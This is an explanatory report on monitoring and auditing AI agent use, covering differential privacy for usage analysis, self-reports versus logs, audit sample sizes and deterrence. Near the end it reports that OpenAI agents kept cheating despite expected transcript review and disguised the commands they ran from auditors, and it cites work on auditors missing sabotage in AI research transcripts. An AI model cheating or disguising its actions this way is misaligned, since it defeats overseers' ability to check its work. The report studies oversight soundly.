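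Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, because the two probabilities must be closer together. δ (delta), often around one in 100,000, is a small allowance for cases that the first term alone does not cover.

For example, suppose the wholesaler publishes how many sessions last month used an unfamiliar bank account. The true count is 13 if the clerk's session was one of them and 12 if it was not. A colleague who knows about the other 12 could learn from an exact count whether the clerk had done it. The wholesaler therefore adds a random whole number z, positive or negative, with probability

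Pr(z) = (1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε) · e^−ε|z|

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the published count has these probabilities:

| Published count | If the clerk's session is included | If it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6% | 17% | 0.37 |
| 12 | 17% | 46% | 0.37 |
| 13 | 46% | 17% | 2.7 |
| 14 | 17% | 6% | 2.7 |

The ratio is always between 1/e (about 0.37) and e (about 2.7). If the colleague initially thought there was a 50% chance the clerk was involved, the published count could raise that to at most 73%. The guarantee applies to every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote all the other records, so planting conversations does not defeat it.

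The noise that differential privacy adds typically changes the count by one or two. That is a roughly 10% error in a count of 13 but a negligible one in a count of 13,000. Like minimum cluster sizes, differential privacy reduces accuracy most where the numbers are small.

### Urania and its cost in accuracy

Counts are easy to protect in this way, but Clio publishes text, and Tamkin and colleagues thought it difficult to give free text a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way around this by preventing the model that writes the descriptions from seeing any conversations. (Kairouz, one of the three authors of the CLIOPATRA paper, also worked on Urania, and Google, which employs him, competes with Anthropic.)

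Urania starts much as Clio does, with a summary and an embedding of each conversation. It then adds noise when it calculates the central points of the clusters, the size of each cluster and a count of keywords. For the keyword count, a model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania keeps the keywords with the highest noisy totals, and another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. The description cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, because the keywords are already private.

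Each noisy calculation has its own ε, and the total is their sum. Liu and colleagues tested four levels of privacy on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Each total below includes an ε of 1 for choosing the list of keywords.

| The researchers' label | Total ε | Largest ratio allowed (e^ε) | Topics preserved |
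|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 150 | 8% |

At the "high" setting, Urania lost more than 90% of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at "very low" to 300. Even this setting's privacy guarantee is weak, because a ratio of 150 could in theory raise a suspicion of 50% to more than 99%. Actual leaks may be much smaller, but the formal guarantee alone would not reassure a cautious user.

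The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because its list of keywords didn't include "Russian". Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time, but this is poor evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored each description separately from 1 to 5.

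Liu and colleagues also tested whether the published descriptions revealed that one sensitive conversation was among 100. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With 200 runs, chance alone could explain a difference that small.

In CLIOPATRA, a tougher test, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible illnesses, which favoured the attacker. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description. At ε = 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen it was 100%. Both values of ε are so high that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, so the improvement at 25 came from how the noise happened to affect this attack.

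Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and most people have many. If someone contributes n records, the limit on the ratio rises from e^ε to e^(nε). If a provider treated each tool call as a separate record, the limit for the clerk's five-call session would be e^5, or about 150, even at ε = 1. Liu and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting everything a user contributes.

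## How far can users' own reports of their use be trusted?

A provider that cannot read its customers' conversations, or would rather not, can ask them what they do. In surveys and interviews, people describe their use afterwards. People who think something has gone wrong file complaints and incident reports. In a declaration of purpose, someone formally tells a provider or an employer, usually in advance, what they will use an agent for.

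Users' own reports can supply facts that logs don't contain. The log of the clerk's session contains the instruction to use account 9035, but not why the clerk wanted that account, whether customer 208 paid into it, or whether the clerk had first tried the same thing with another company's chatbot.

### Interviews and usage data

Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about their use of AI at work. Of these, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning that it worked on tasks with them, and 35% as automation, meaning that it did tasks for them. Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude showed a more even split, with 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

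The interview and usage figures come from different groups and measure different things, so the gap between them does not establish that people exaggerate how much they collaborate with AI. Anthropic recruited the professionals it interviewed through crowdwork platforms, and they could use any AI product, while the usage data came from Claude's users. The interview figure is also a share of people rather than a share of tasks, as in the usage data. If ten people each used AI for 100 tasks and handed over 45 of them completely, all ten could truthfully say that AI mainly worked with them. The interviews would then show 100% augmentation and the usage data 55%.

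Anthropic suggests other explanations too. People may rework Claude's text after the chat ends, making their work more collaborative than the conversation suggests. They may also see themselves as more involved than they are. Embarrassment could contribute, since 69% of the 1,000 participants from general occupations mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker hid their AI use from colleagues. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

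A better design links each person's answers to the same person's sessions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did this with an 11-question survey and automated labels for each user's conversations. In its June 2026 report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a random sample of up to 20 sessions each. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic had observed people doing with Claude in the same occupations. This comparison can't test whether respondents answered honestly, because the survey asked what AI could do, while the usage data covered what people had used Claude for. The respondents were also unrepresentative, as about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

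The linked survey is more useful for information that logs don't contain. It found that 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year, and that those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their work. The second finding required both the survey and the logs. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about losing their jobs to AI. Even a simple measure of use may require a survey. Anthropic's own staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, which can't be calculated from Claude's logs because they don't cover the rest of the work.

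Reports about consequences are harder to check. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI tools made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. But in an experiment from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, according to a February update by METR (2026). The experiment does not refute the survey, because it studied a different group and measured speed rather than value. METR still has doubts about the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured productivity.

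Measurements can also be wrong. When METR started a new experiment in August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small, and METR considers the results unreliable.

### The same students, a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared students' own reports of their AI use with logs of the same work. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Some students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. About a week later, the researchers asked the students what they had used and for what purpose. A language model sorted the saved ChatGPT conversations into the same categories.

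| Purpose | Students using ChatGPT for it, according to the logs | Students reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The students were fairly accurate about whether they had used AI at all. Permission to use AI raised use by 65.9 percentage points in the logs and by 60.9 in the students' reports, even though the question covered every AI tool and the logs covered only the supplied account. The students were less accurate about what they had used AI for, especially writing. Drafting was only 59% as common in their reports as in the logs, while explanations were 82% as common.

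Embarrassment about letting AI write an essay could explain this pattern, although these students had permission. A difference in definitions could also explain it. A student who asked ChatGPT for one sentence might not call that drafting, but the language model might classify it that way. Contractor and Reyes found a clear problem of this kind in the "other" category, where the model had counted replies such as "yes" and "sure" as uses of AI, which students would not have listed in a survey.

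Access to AI raised the share of students whom supervisors saw breaking the test's rules by 5.6 percentage points, but it raised the share who admitted breaking them by 9.6 points. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that people always hide their misconduct or that observers always notice it.

### Paid research participants

Workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, have a stronger reason to hide their use of AI, because researchers can refuse to pay them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 504 workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes.

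Another 1,996 workers took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without the researcher knowing who admitted it. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some people see three harmless statements, while others see the same three plus the sensitive one. If the first group averaged 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, about 14% of people would have counted the sensitive statement. The actual estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers. Embarrassment therefore probably doesn't explain much under-reporting, though the experiment could have missed a gap of several percentage points.

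Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68.4% had used it to help with at least one study. Different people had answered the survey, but about 63% of them also used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, about 43% of the whole survey sample had used AI on a study, three to four times the share that reported it.

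Much of this gap may come from the word "ever" in the survey question. AI had helped with only 1% of the 712,930 recorded submissions, and each person had made about 1,750 on average. Someone who used ChatGPT for two of them would count as a user in the logs and could easily have forgotten. Of the 408 people, only 13.5% had used it for at least 2% of their submissions, and 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even an honest answer would therefore be a poor measure of how much a person had used AI.

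### Evidence from phones and social media

Researchers have compared reports with logs for much longer in studies of phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 such comparisons from 44 studies. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reported use therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

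In a related analysis of 49 comparisons, average reported use was within 5% of average logged use in only three. People over-reported their use in 23 comparisons and under-reported it in 23, so researchers cannot correct survey answers by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Results also varied widely between studies, for reasons that Parry and colleagues could not identify.

Most of these studies asked how long or how often people had used their phones, which is hard to remember because people pick them up so often. Users may find it even harder to report how many actions an agent took. The clerk typed one prompt and may not know that the agent made five tool calls. But the clerk should find it easier to remember sending payment reminders than to estimate minutes of phone use.

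Vague answers are another problem. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, asked 103 TikTok users how often they had used the app in the past month, with choices from "never" to "constantly". The answers correlated moderately to strongly (0.47 to 0.65) with four measures from the users' data files. But among the people who answered "sometimes", one had received 99 videos and another 19,526. If the wholesaler's staff reported that they "sometimes" let the agent send emails without checking them, their answers would be similarly hard to interpret.

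People may report their use more accurately when asked more specific questions soon after the event. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared reports by 495 adolescents with software that tracked their phones. The software recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. Answers given just after the tracking period averaged 1.63 hours, while answers about the past year averaged 1.44. The first two averages may be close partly because individual errors cancelled out, and people who know that software is tracking them may pay more attention to their use. The answers about the past year also covered a different period from the one the software tracked.

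### When the log is at fault

In an early study by Junco, students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, more than five times the 26 minutes that software recorded. However, as *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* points out, the software was installed on their computers and did not cover their phones or tablets. A student who spent 26 minutes on Facebook at a computer and 119 minutes on a phone would have been right to report 145. Nobody knows how much of the gap came from phones, so the study cannot show how much the students exaggerated.

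Logs of AI use can also be incomplete, because they miss what people do on other services. Of the 408 people in the Prolific study, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month. The researchers had no records of that use and knew about it only because they had asked. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) notes that the logs of a course's own AI tool could not show how much students used ChatGPT. If the clerk reported using AI for 20 emails and the wholesaler's log contained three, the wholesaler should ask which products the clerk was counting before accusing the clerk of lying.

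A log can also overcount a person's use. Parry and colleagues warn that tracking software may count background activity as active use. Similarly, if the wholesaler's agent sent scheduled reminders overnight through the clerk's account, a log could count hundreds of emails as the clerk's own activity.

### Complaints and incident reports

The wholesaler began its investigation, opening one session out of 100,000, because customer 208 complained. The customer knew that it had paid, which the agent's log could not show. A complaint can therefore help even when the person complaining knows nothing about the agent.

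Complaints are a poor measure of how many incidents occur, because people must notice a problem and then decide to report it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, and OpenAI's monitor flagged problems that its employees had not reported. People may also complain about harmless behaviour, or leave out details an investigator needs.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to help ordinary users find and report harmful AI behaviour. In a three-week test, 45 people used it to look for biases in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They could compare images from different prompts side by side, see what other people had found, and fill in a structured report. They could also discuss and verify the reports.

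The comparisons help users test a suspicion before they report it. In preliminary sessions with 11 people, one participant asked for pictures of "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the model combined people with objects, and then tried the same prompt with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. Others found more to say about places they had lived or jobs they knew, which a company's own testers may not know about. But most did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to.

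Deng and colleagues then interviewed ten people who work on generative AI in industry and showed them data and reports from the trial. The interviewees found the reports insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. This is evidence that the system is useful, but agreement among users and developers doesn't establish how common a harm is. The 45 participants were also looking for problems, unlike the wholesaler's customers, who are trying to pay their bills.

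Anyone can check a report about an image generator by entering the prompt again and seeing whether similar pictures appear. Reports about agents would need a different kind of check. The clerk's session, for example, should not be rerun, because the agent might send another false payment request. To verify customer 208's complaint, the wholesaler needs the original email, the agent's log and the bank's records. A customer could forge an email to excuse a late payment, although cryptography can help prove that a reported message is genuine.

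### Declarations of purpose

A customer's declaration can give a provider information about the customer's intentions before anything goes wrong. Anthropic believed that many apparent data thefts in its API traffic were security tests, but it could not be sure. If a customer had declared that it tested its clients' security, Anthropic would have had some evidence for the innocent explanation. But a criminal could make the same declaration, so the provider would need to check it, for example by asking to see the client's written permission.

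The provider or the operator can also compare a declaration with the log. If the wholesaler declares that its agent only sends payment reminders, a rule can flag any attempt to open personnel files. The rule may raise a false alert if the wholesaler later gives the agent a new job and forgets to update the declaration. A broad declaration such as "office administration" would avoid that problem, but it would permit almost anything.

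The clerk's session would pass this check because the agent did send payment reminders. The manager who made the declaration may have been honest and known nothing about account 9035. A company's declaration describes the company's intentions, which an individual user may not share.

Users' promises to follow a rule are also hard to trust if nobody can check them. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions, all with payment decisions available, to studies that had explicitly banned AI. The researchers running the studies approved and paid for all 60, presumably without knowing about the AI use, since they had no access to the workers' ChatGPT histories.

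### Honest mistakes and deliberate misreporting

Suppose the wholesaler interviews the clerk a month after the session, and the clerk says that all three reminders used the company's usual account. The log contradicts this, but the clerk may have forgotten, copied the number from the wrong document without noticing, or lied. The payroll record, which is independent of both the interview and the agent's log, links account 9035 to the clerk and makes an innocent mistake much less likely.

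With many reports, the direction of the errors can help distinguish honest mistakes from concealment. If staff forget things at random, some should report too much use of the agent and others too little. If nearly all of them leave out uses that company policy forbids, deliberate concealment becomes more likely, though not certain, because honest errors can also fall mostly in one direction. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which people's accuracy depended on how much they used digital media and on their well-being.

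The wholesaler can reduce honest mistakes by asking staff about last week instead of last year, defining terms such as "drafting", and naming the products it means. Those changes will do little about staff who have an incentive to lie. To check their reports, the wholesaler needs records that staff cannot alter, such as the email service's list of sent messages, and it needs to compare the reports with those records often enough to find the differences.

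## How many events must be audited to find a problem?

The wholesaler cannot check all 100,000 monthly sessions against the email service's list of sent messages, so it has to decide how many to check. If auditors pick sessions at random, the total number of sessions has little effect on how many they need to check. That depends mainly on how common problems are and how often an auditor who opens a problem session recognises it.

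### The chance of finding at least one problem

Let p be the share of sessions with a problem, and d the chance that an auditor who examines such a session recognises the problem. One random audit finds a problem with probability pd and finds nothing with probability 1 − pd. If the audits are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n, so

chance of finding at least one problem = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

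Take p = 1% and an auditor who never misses anything (d = 1). A hundred audits might seem enough to find a one-in-a-hundred problem, but they find nothing 37% of the time. Three hundred audits find nothing only 5% of the time. For a target chance C, the formula becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − pd)

*Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, a European assessment of measures against foot-and-mouth disease, uses this version to work out how many samples to collect when a farm may be infected. For the wholesaler, again at five minutes per session, it gives these numbers:

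| Sessions with a problem (p) | Chance of recognising one (d) | Audits needed for a 95% chance | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 | 499 hours |

About 3,000 audits would also be enough for a provider with 100 million sessions, as long as 0.1% of those sessions had a problem. Small organisations are an exception. If a firm has 1,000 sessions and one of them is bad, its auditors must read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

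An audit that is likely to find some problem can still be likely to miss a particular one. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would have only a 3% chance of including the clerk's session. The wholesaler would probably discover that something was wrong with its agents, but customer 208 would still get the wrong account number.

Whether 250 hours is worth paying for depends on the harm. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe a method from animal health that adds the cost of checking to the expected cost of missing the problem. Suppose each audit costs 4 in wages, 100 sessions a month each divert a payment of 1,240, and finding one case would let the wholesaler stop the rest. An extra audit is then worth its cost until

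124,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^n = 4

which gives n ≈ 3,400. If the wholesaler thinks there is only a 10% chance that such a scheme exists, the answer falls to about 1,100.

### Auditors who miss the problem

A hurried auditor could open the clerk's session, see three polite reminders and miss the problem. Veterinary scientists have a similar difficulty when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease, because tests miss some infected animals. Their standard formula is the one above, with d as the test's sensitivity. They usually ignore false positives, because somebody investigates each positive result until it is confirmed or ruled out. The wholesaler could do the same by counting a problem only after a manager has confirmed it against the payroll or bank records.

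Longer records do not guarantee a high d. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors with full records did not do significantly better than chance.

More data cannot make up for records that lack the necessary evidence. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained automated auditors to detect when a developer had answered a query with a model's response to a different input. The models were small classifiers that gave yes-or-no answers. Given only those answers, the auditors did no better than chance, even with 1,400 queries per model to learn from. They improved when they also had access to the models' internal calculations. In a separate task, measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people, the answers alone contained the relevant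 information, and more queries helped a great deal.

The queries in this experiment were training data, so they are not quite the same as audits, but the formula leads to a similar conclusion. If a log omits bank account numbers, an auditor who relies on it cannot recognise the clerk's false reminder, so d = 0 and the chance of finding it is zero for any n.

An average d can also mislead. Suppose auditors always recognise diverted payments but never recognise leaked files, and the two are equally common. Then d is 0.5, and the formula correctly gives the chance of finding some problem, but no number of audits will find a leaked file. The wholesaler could estimate d by planting known problems of each kind among the sampled sessions. If auditors recognised 14 of 20 planted cases, d would be about 0.7, provided real cases are no harder to recognise.

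### What a clean sample establishes

When auditors find no problems, the wholesaler can still put an upper limit on the share of sessions that have them. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the calculation to surgeons reporting operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

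This "rule of three" follows from the detection formula. If we accept a 5% chance of a clean sample when the problem rate is p, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper limit on p is about 3/n. If auditors catch only a fraction d of the problems they review, the limit becomes 3/(nd).

If auditors find no problems in a sample of 300 sessions, the problem rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 of the wholesaler's sessions each month. If they find none in 3,000, up to 100 sessions a month could still have problems, or up to 200 if auditors recognise only half of the problems they review.

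The 95% is how often a sample would reveal a problem at that rate. It isn't the probability that the agents are safe, which also depends on what the wholesaler had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose either 1% of sessions have a problem or none do. If the wholesaler initially considered these equally likely, 300 clean audits reduce the chance of a problem to about 5%. If it was already 90% sure there was a problem, perhaps because several customers had complained, the same result leaves a 31% chance.

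*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a guide to disease surveillance in the EU, warns that one positive test does not show that the rate is above the level the sample was designed to detect. A sample of 300 audits is designed to detect a problem rate of 1%, but it has a 26% chance of finding a problem even if the true rate is 0.1%. A single finding is enough reason to investigate, but it gives only a rough idea of how many other cases there are.

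Meletis and colleagues stress that investigators should define the case, the population, the period and the lowest rate they want to detect before they start. The wholesaler might check whether at least 0.1% of all the reminder agent's sessions in September included a payment request with an unapproved account. It could then infer little from a clean result about leaked files or the agent's behavior in October, especially if the provider had updated the model in between.

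The rule of three also assumes that auditors draw sessions independently. It might be more convenient to choose 30 clerks and read 100 sessions from each, but sessions by the same clerk tend to be alike. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction for animals from the same herd, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number sampled from each group, and ρ measures how similar the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, D is 5.95, so the 3,000 sessions give as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the upper limit on the problem rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. With misuse, ρ could be much higher, because a clerk who diverts one payment may well divert others. Drawing sessions at random from the whole month avoids this loss of precision.

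### Random, stratified and risk-weighted selection

Auditors can improve their chances by looking where problems are more likely. Suppose 5,000 of the wholesaler's sessions name a bank account that isn't on the company's list, and these contain 60 of the month's 100 problem sessions. The other 95,000 sessions contain 40. With d = 1, the wholesaler could spend a budget of 300 audits in several ways:

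| Method | Unlisted-account sessions audited | Other sessions audited | Chance of finding at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 15 | About 285 | 26% |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 15 | 285 | 26% |
| Stratified and risk-weighted, half from each group | 150 | 150 | 85% |
| Unlisted accounts only | 300 | 0 | 97% |

Stratified selection divides the sessions into groups and draws at random within each. Taking a proportional number from each group guarantees that auditors examine every group, but here it hardly changes the chance of finding a problem. Risk-weighted selection makes suspicious sessions more likely to be audited. Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating on higher-risk groups for this reason.

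Auditing only sessions with unlisted accounts gives the highest chance in the table of finding a problem, provided the wholesaler has judged the risk correctly. If the 100 problem sessions were spread evenly, the chance would be 26%, the same as for a random sample. If clerks learned that auditors read only sessions with unlisted accounts, they could move their misconduct to other sessions, and the auditors would find none of it.

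Risk-weighted samples can give a fair estimate of the total, as long as every session has a known chance of selection above zero. Suppose auditors take 150 sessions from each group and find two problems, both involving unlisted accounts. Each audited session in the unlisted-account group represents about 33 sessions, so the estimate is 67 problem sessions. Treating the 300 audits as one simple random sample would give 667, ten times too many. The estimate of 67 is uncertain because, even though all 150 audits in the other group were clean, up to 2% of that group, or 1,900 sessions, could have a problem.

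### Estimating what the alerts missed

Triggered audits examine only the sessions that raised an alert, so they cannot show how many problems the alert system missed. The system in the earlier example detected 90 of 100 harmful sessions and raised 999 false alerts. A much worse system that detected only 9% of harmful sessions, in a month with 1,000 of them, would also raise 90 true alerts, along with 990 false ones. Staff who examined every alert would see almost the same results in both cases, although the first system missed ten harmful sessions and the second missed 910.

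Auditing a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert can distinguish a system that missed 910 harmful sessions from one that missed ten. A sample of 300 perfect audits would have a 94% chance of finding at least one harmful session if the system had missed 910, but only a 3% chance if it had missed ten.

Showing that the system works well takes many more audits. After 300 clean audits, the wholesaler's system could still have missed up to about 990 harmful sessions, so it might be detecting as few as 8% of them. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least half, auditors would need about 3,300 clean audits. OpenAI's random 5% sample of activity that its probes have cleared serves this purpose, but it cannot reveal problems that the reviewing model also misses.

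### Comprehension audits

Sampling needs far fewer audits to find a problem when the problem is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whether researchers at AI companies understand the work that AI does for them. An auditor chooses an experiment or a change to a system and questions the people responsible, who must answer without AI assistance. If they don't adequately understand an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they do.

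The proposal responds to signs that people are reviewing code less thoroughly. In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments do not prove that people understand less, so the proposal relies on interviews.

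The proposed audit budget depends on the share of audits that would end in a failing grade:

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

Bodkin and colleagues describe 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget. It would be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main concern, and one failure would lead to closer scrutiny. But 17 random audits would have only a 1.7% chance of finding a problem that affects one session in a thousand, so we can't assume the same budget would be enough to detect misuse by customers.

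The failure rate already includes d, because a gap in understanding leads to a failing grade only if the auditor notices it. If staff did not understand 25% of the work and auditors noticed half of these cases, the failure rate would be 12.5%. Seventeen audits would then have a 90% chance of finding a failure, and 35 would have a 99% chance. Auditors might miss gaps if staff study beforehand, so the proposal gives staff only short notice. Auditors might also be lenient if they depend on the company for money or access.

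The calculation assumes that auditors select work at random and that failures are independent. Failures might not be independent if, for example, one team stopped reading its code and all its projects failed while other teams' projects passed. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some work at random or by team and some because it looks risky, and report the two sets of results separately. Auditors may drop a risky-looking case if their preparation satisfies them, but they must complete every audit of work chosen at random or by team. Otherwise, they could drop work that seemed fine, and the results would exaggerate the failure rate. No company has tried the scheme yet, so the real failure rate is unknown.

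### When audits make misreporting unprofitable

Audits can also change people's behaviour before anyone examines a record. Let q be the probability that auditors examine a particular report, F the penalty if they find it false, and g what the person gains by misreporting and keeps even if caught. On average, misreporting is worth g − qdF, so it does not pay when

qdF > g

The clerk gains 1,240 from the diverted payment. If losing the job would cost the clerk 40,000, qd has to be above 3.1% to deter the clerk. Auditing 3,000 of the 100,000 sessions at random is enough to find a one-in-a-thousand problem, but it gives q = 3%. Even with perfect auditors, the expected penalty is then 1,200, which is slightly less than the gain and so not quite enough to deter the clerk.

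The total number of sessions matters much more for deterrence than for detection. If a provider with 100 million sessions also audited 3,000, it would have the same chance as the wholesaler of finding a problem that occurs at a given rate. But each session would have only a 0.003% chance of being audited, so the same penalty would have an expected cost of 1.20.

Risk-weighted auditing can deter misconduct with fewer audits. If the wholesaler spent 300 audits on the 5,000 sessions with unlisted accounts, q would be 6% for those sessions, and the clerk's expected penalty would rise to 2,400. The wholesaler would still need to audit some other sessions to stop misconduct from moving to them.

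A fixed penalty, such as losing a job, is less effective against repeated misconduct because it can be imposed only once. With qd at 3.5%, the expected penalty for diverting one payment is 1,400, which is more than the 1,240 gained. But if audits happen only at the end of the month, a clerk who diverts 40 payments gains 49,600 and faces an expected penalty of about 30,400. Penalties that grow with the number of false reports, or audits during the month, would reduce this advantage.

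*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a related problem in lending and insurance, in which only one party can observe their own income and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on the reported income, because the first party would always report whatever made the payment smallest. The best arrangement with fixed audit rules resembles a debt. The borrower pays a set amount without an audit, unless their income is so low that it is worth requesting an audit to pay less.

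For the wholesaler, this suggests checking the reports that benefit the people who make them. A clerk's report that a customer cannot pay deserves more attention than a report of full payment, because the first could cover up a diverted payment. Townsend also showed that, compared with a fixed rule about when to audit, random audits can leave at least one party better off and neither worse off. His basic model relies on the terms of the contract instead of a separate penalty and assumes that every audit reveals the truth (d = 1).

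### Evidence from tax audits

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested the effect of audits on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and none of the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The letters had a significant effect on self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher audit probability. This supports the role of q in the inequality, because the letters changed the audit probability people expected. Random selection made the groups comparable. The result does not show that people stop misreporting exactly when qdF exceeds g. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that announcing high audit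 probabilities also brought in substantial later revenue.

Who reported the income to the tax authority seems to have mattered even more. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, an earlier version of the study, gives an evasion rate of 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported and 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. The authority can compare these reports with tax returns automatically, so it is very likely to notice a false return.

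Some of the gap may reflect differences between the taxpayers or their work, because they did not receive one type of income or the other at random. The gap is still a good reason for the wholesaler to compare its agent's log with the email service's and the bank's records before paying for many more manual audits. Those comparisons would not cover actions that leave no outside record.

The comparison with taxpayers is weaker for people whom a provider cannot identify or punish. A tax authority knows who filed a return and can collect a fine. A provider can close an account, but an attacker using a stolen key loses little, and the key's owner may suffer instead. With F close to zero, the inequality fails even if the provider audits every session. Audits also cannot deter honest mistakes, although they may make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who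 felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

Penalties are even less certain to deter an AI agent. Firing the clerk or closing the wholesaler's account may lead the people who control the agent to supervise it better, but the agent itself has no salary or savings to lose. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident expected someone to check their transcripts for cheating, but METR found that they continued to cheat. They also worked out how to display one command while running another, which would make an auditor less likely to recognise what they had done.

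## Can a provider monitor agents without keeping their content?

Auditors can only sample records that somebody has kept. If the wholesaler's provider deletes every prompt as soon as it answers, it has nothing to sample at the end of the month and nothing to reopen when customer 208 complains. Many businesses want their prompts deleted this way because they contain customers' debts, patients' records or legal advice. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for ways to detect misuse over time that such businesses would accept.

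### Abuse logs and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. For customers it approves, OpenAI leaves the content out of the logs.

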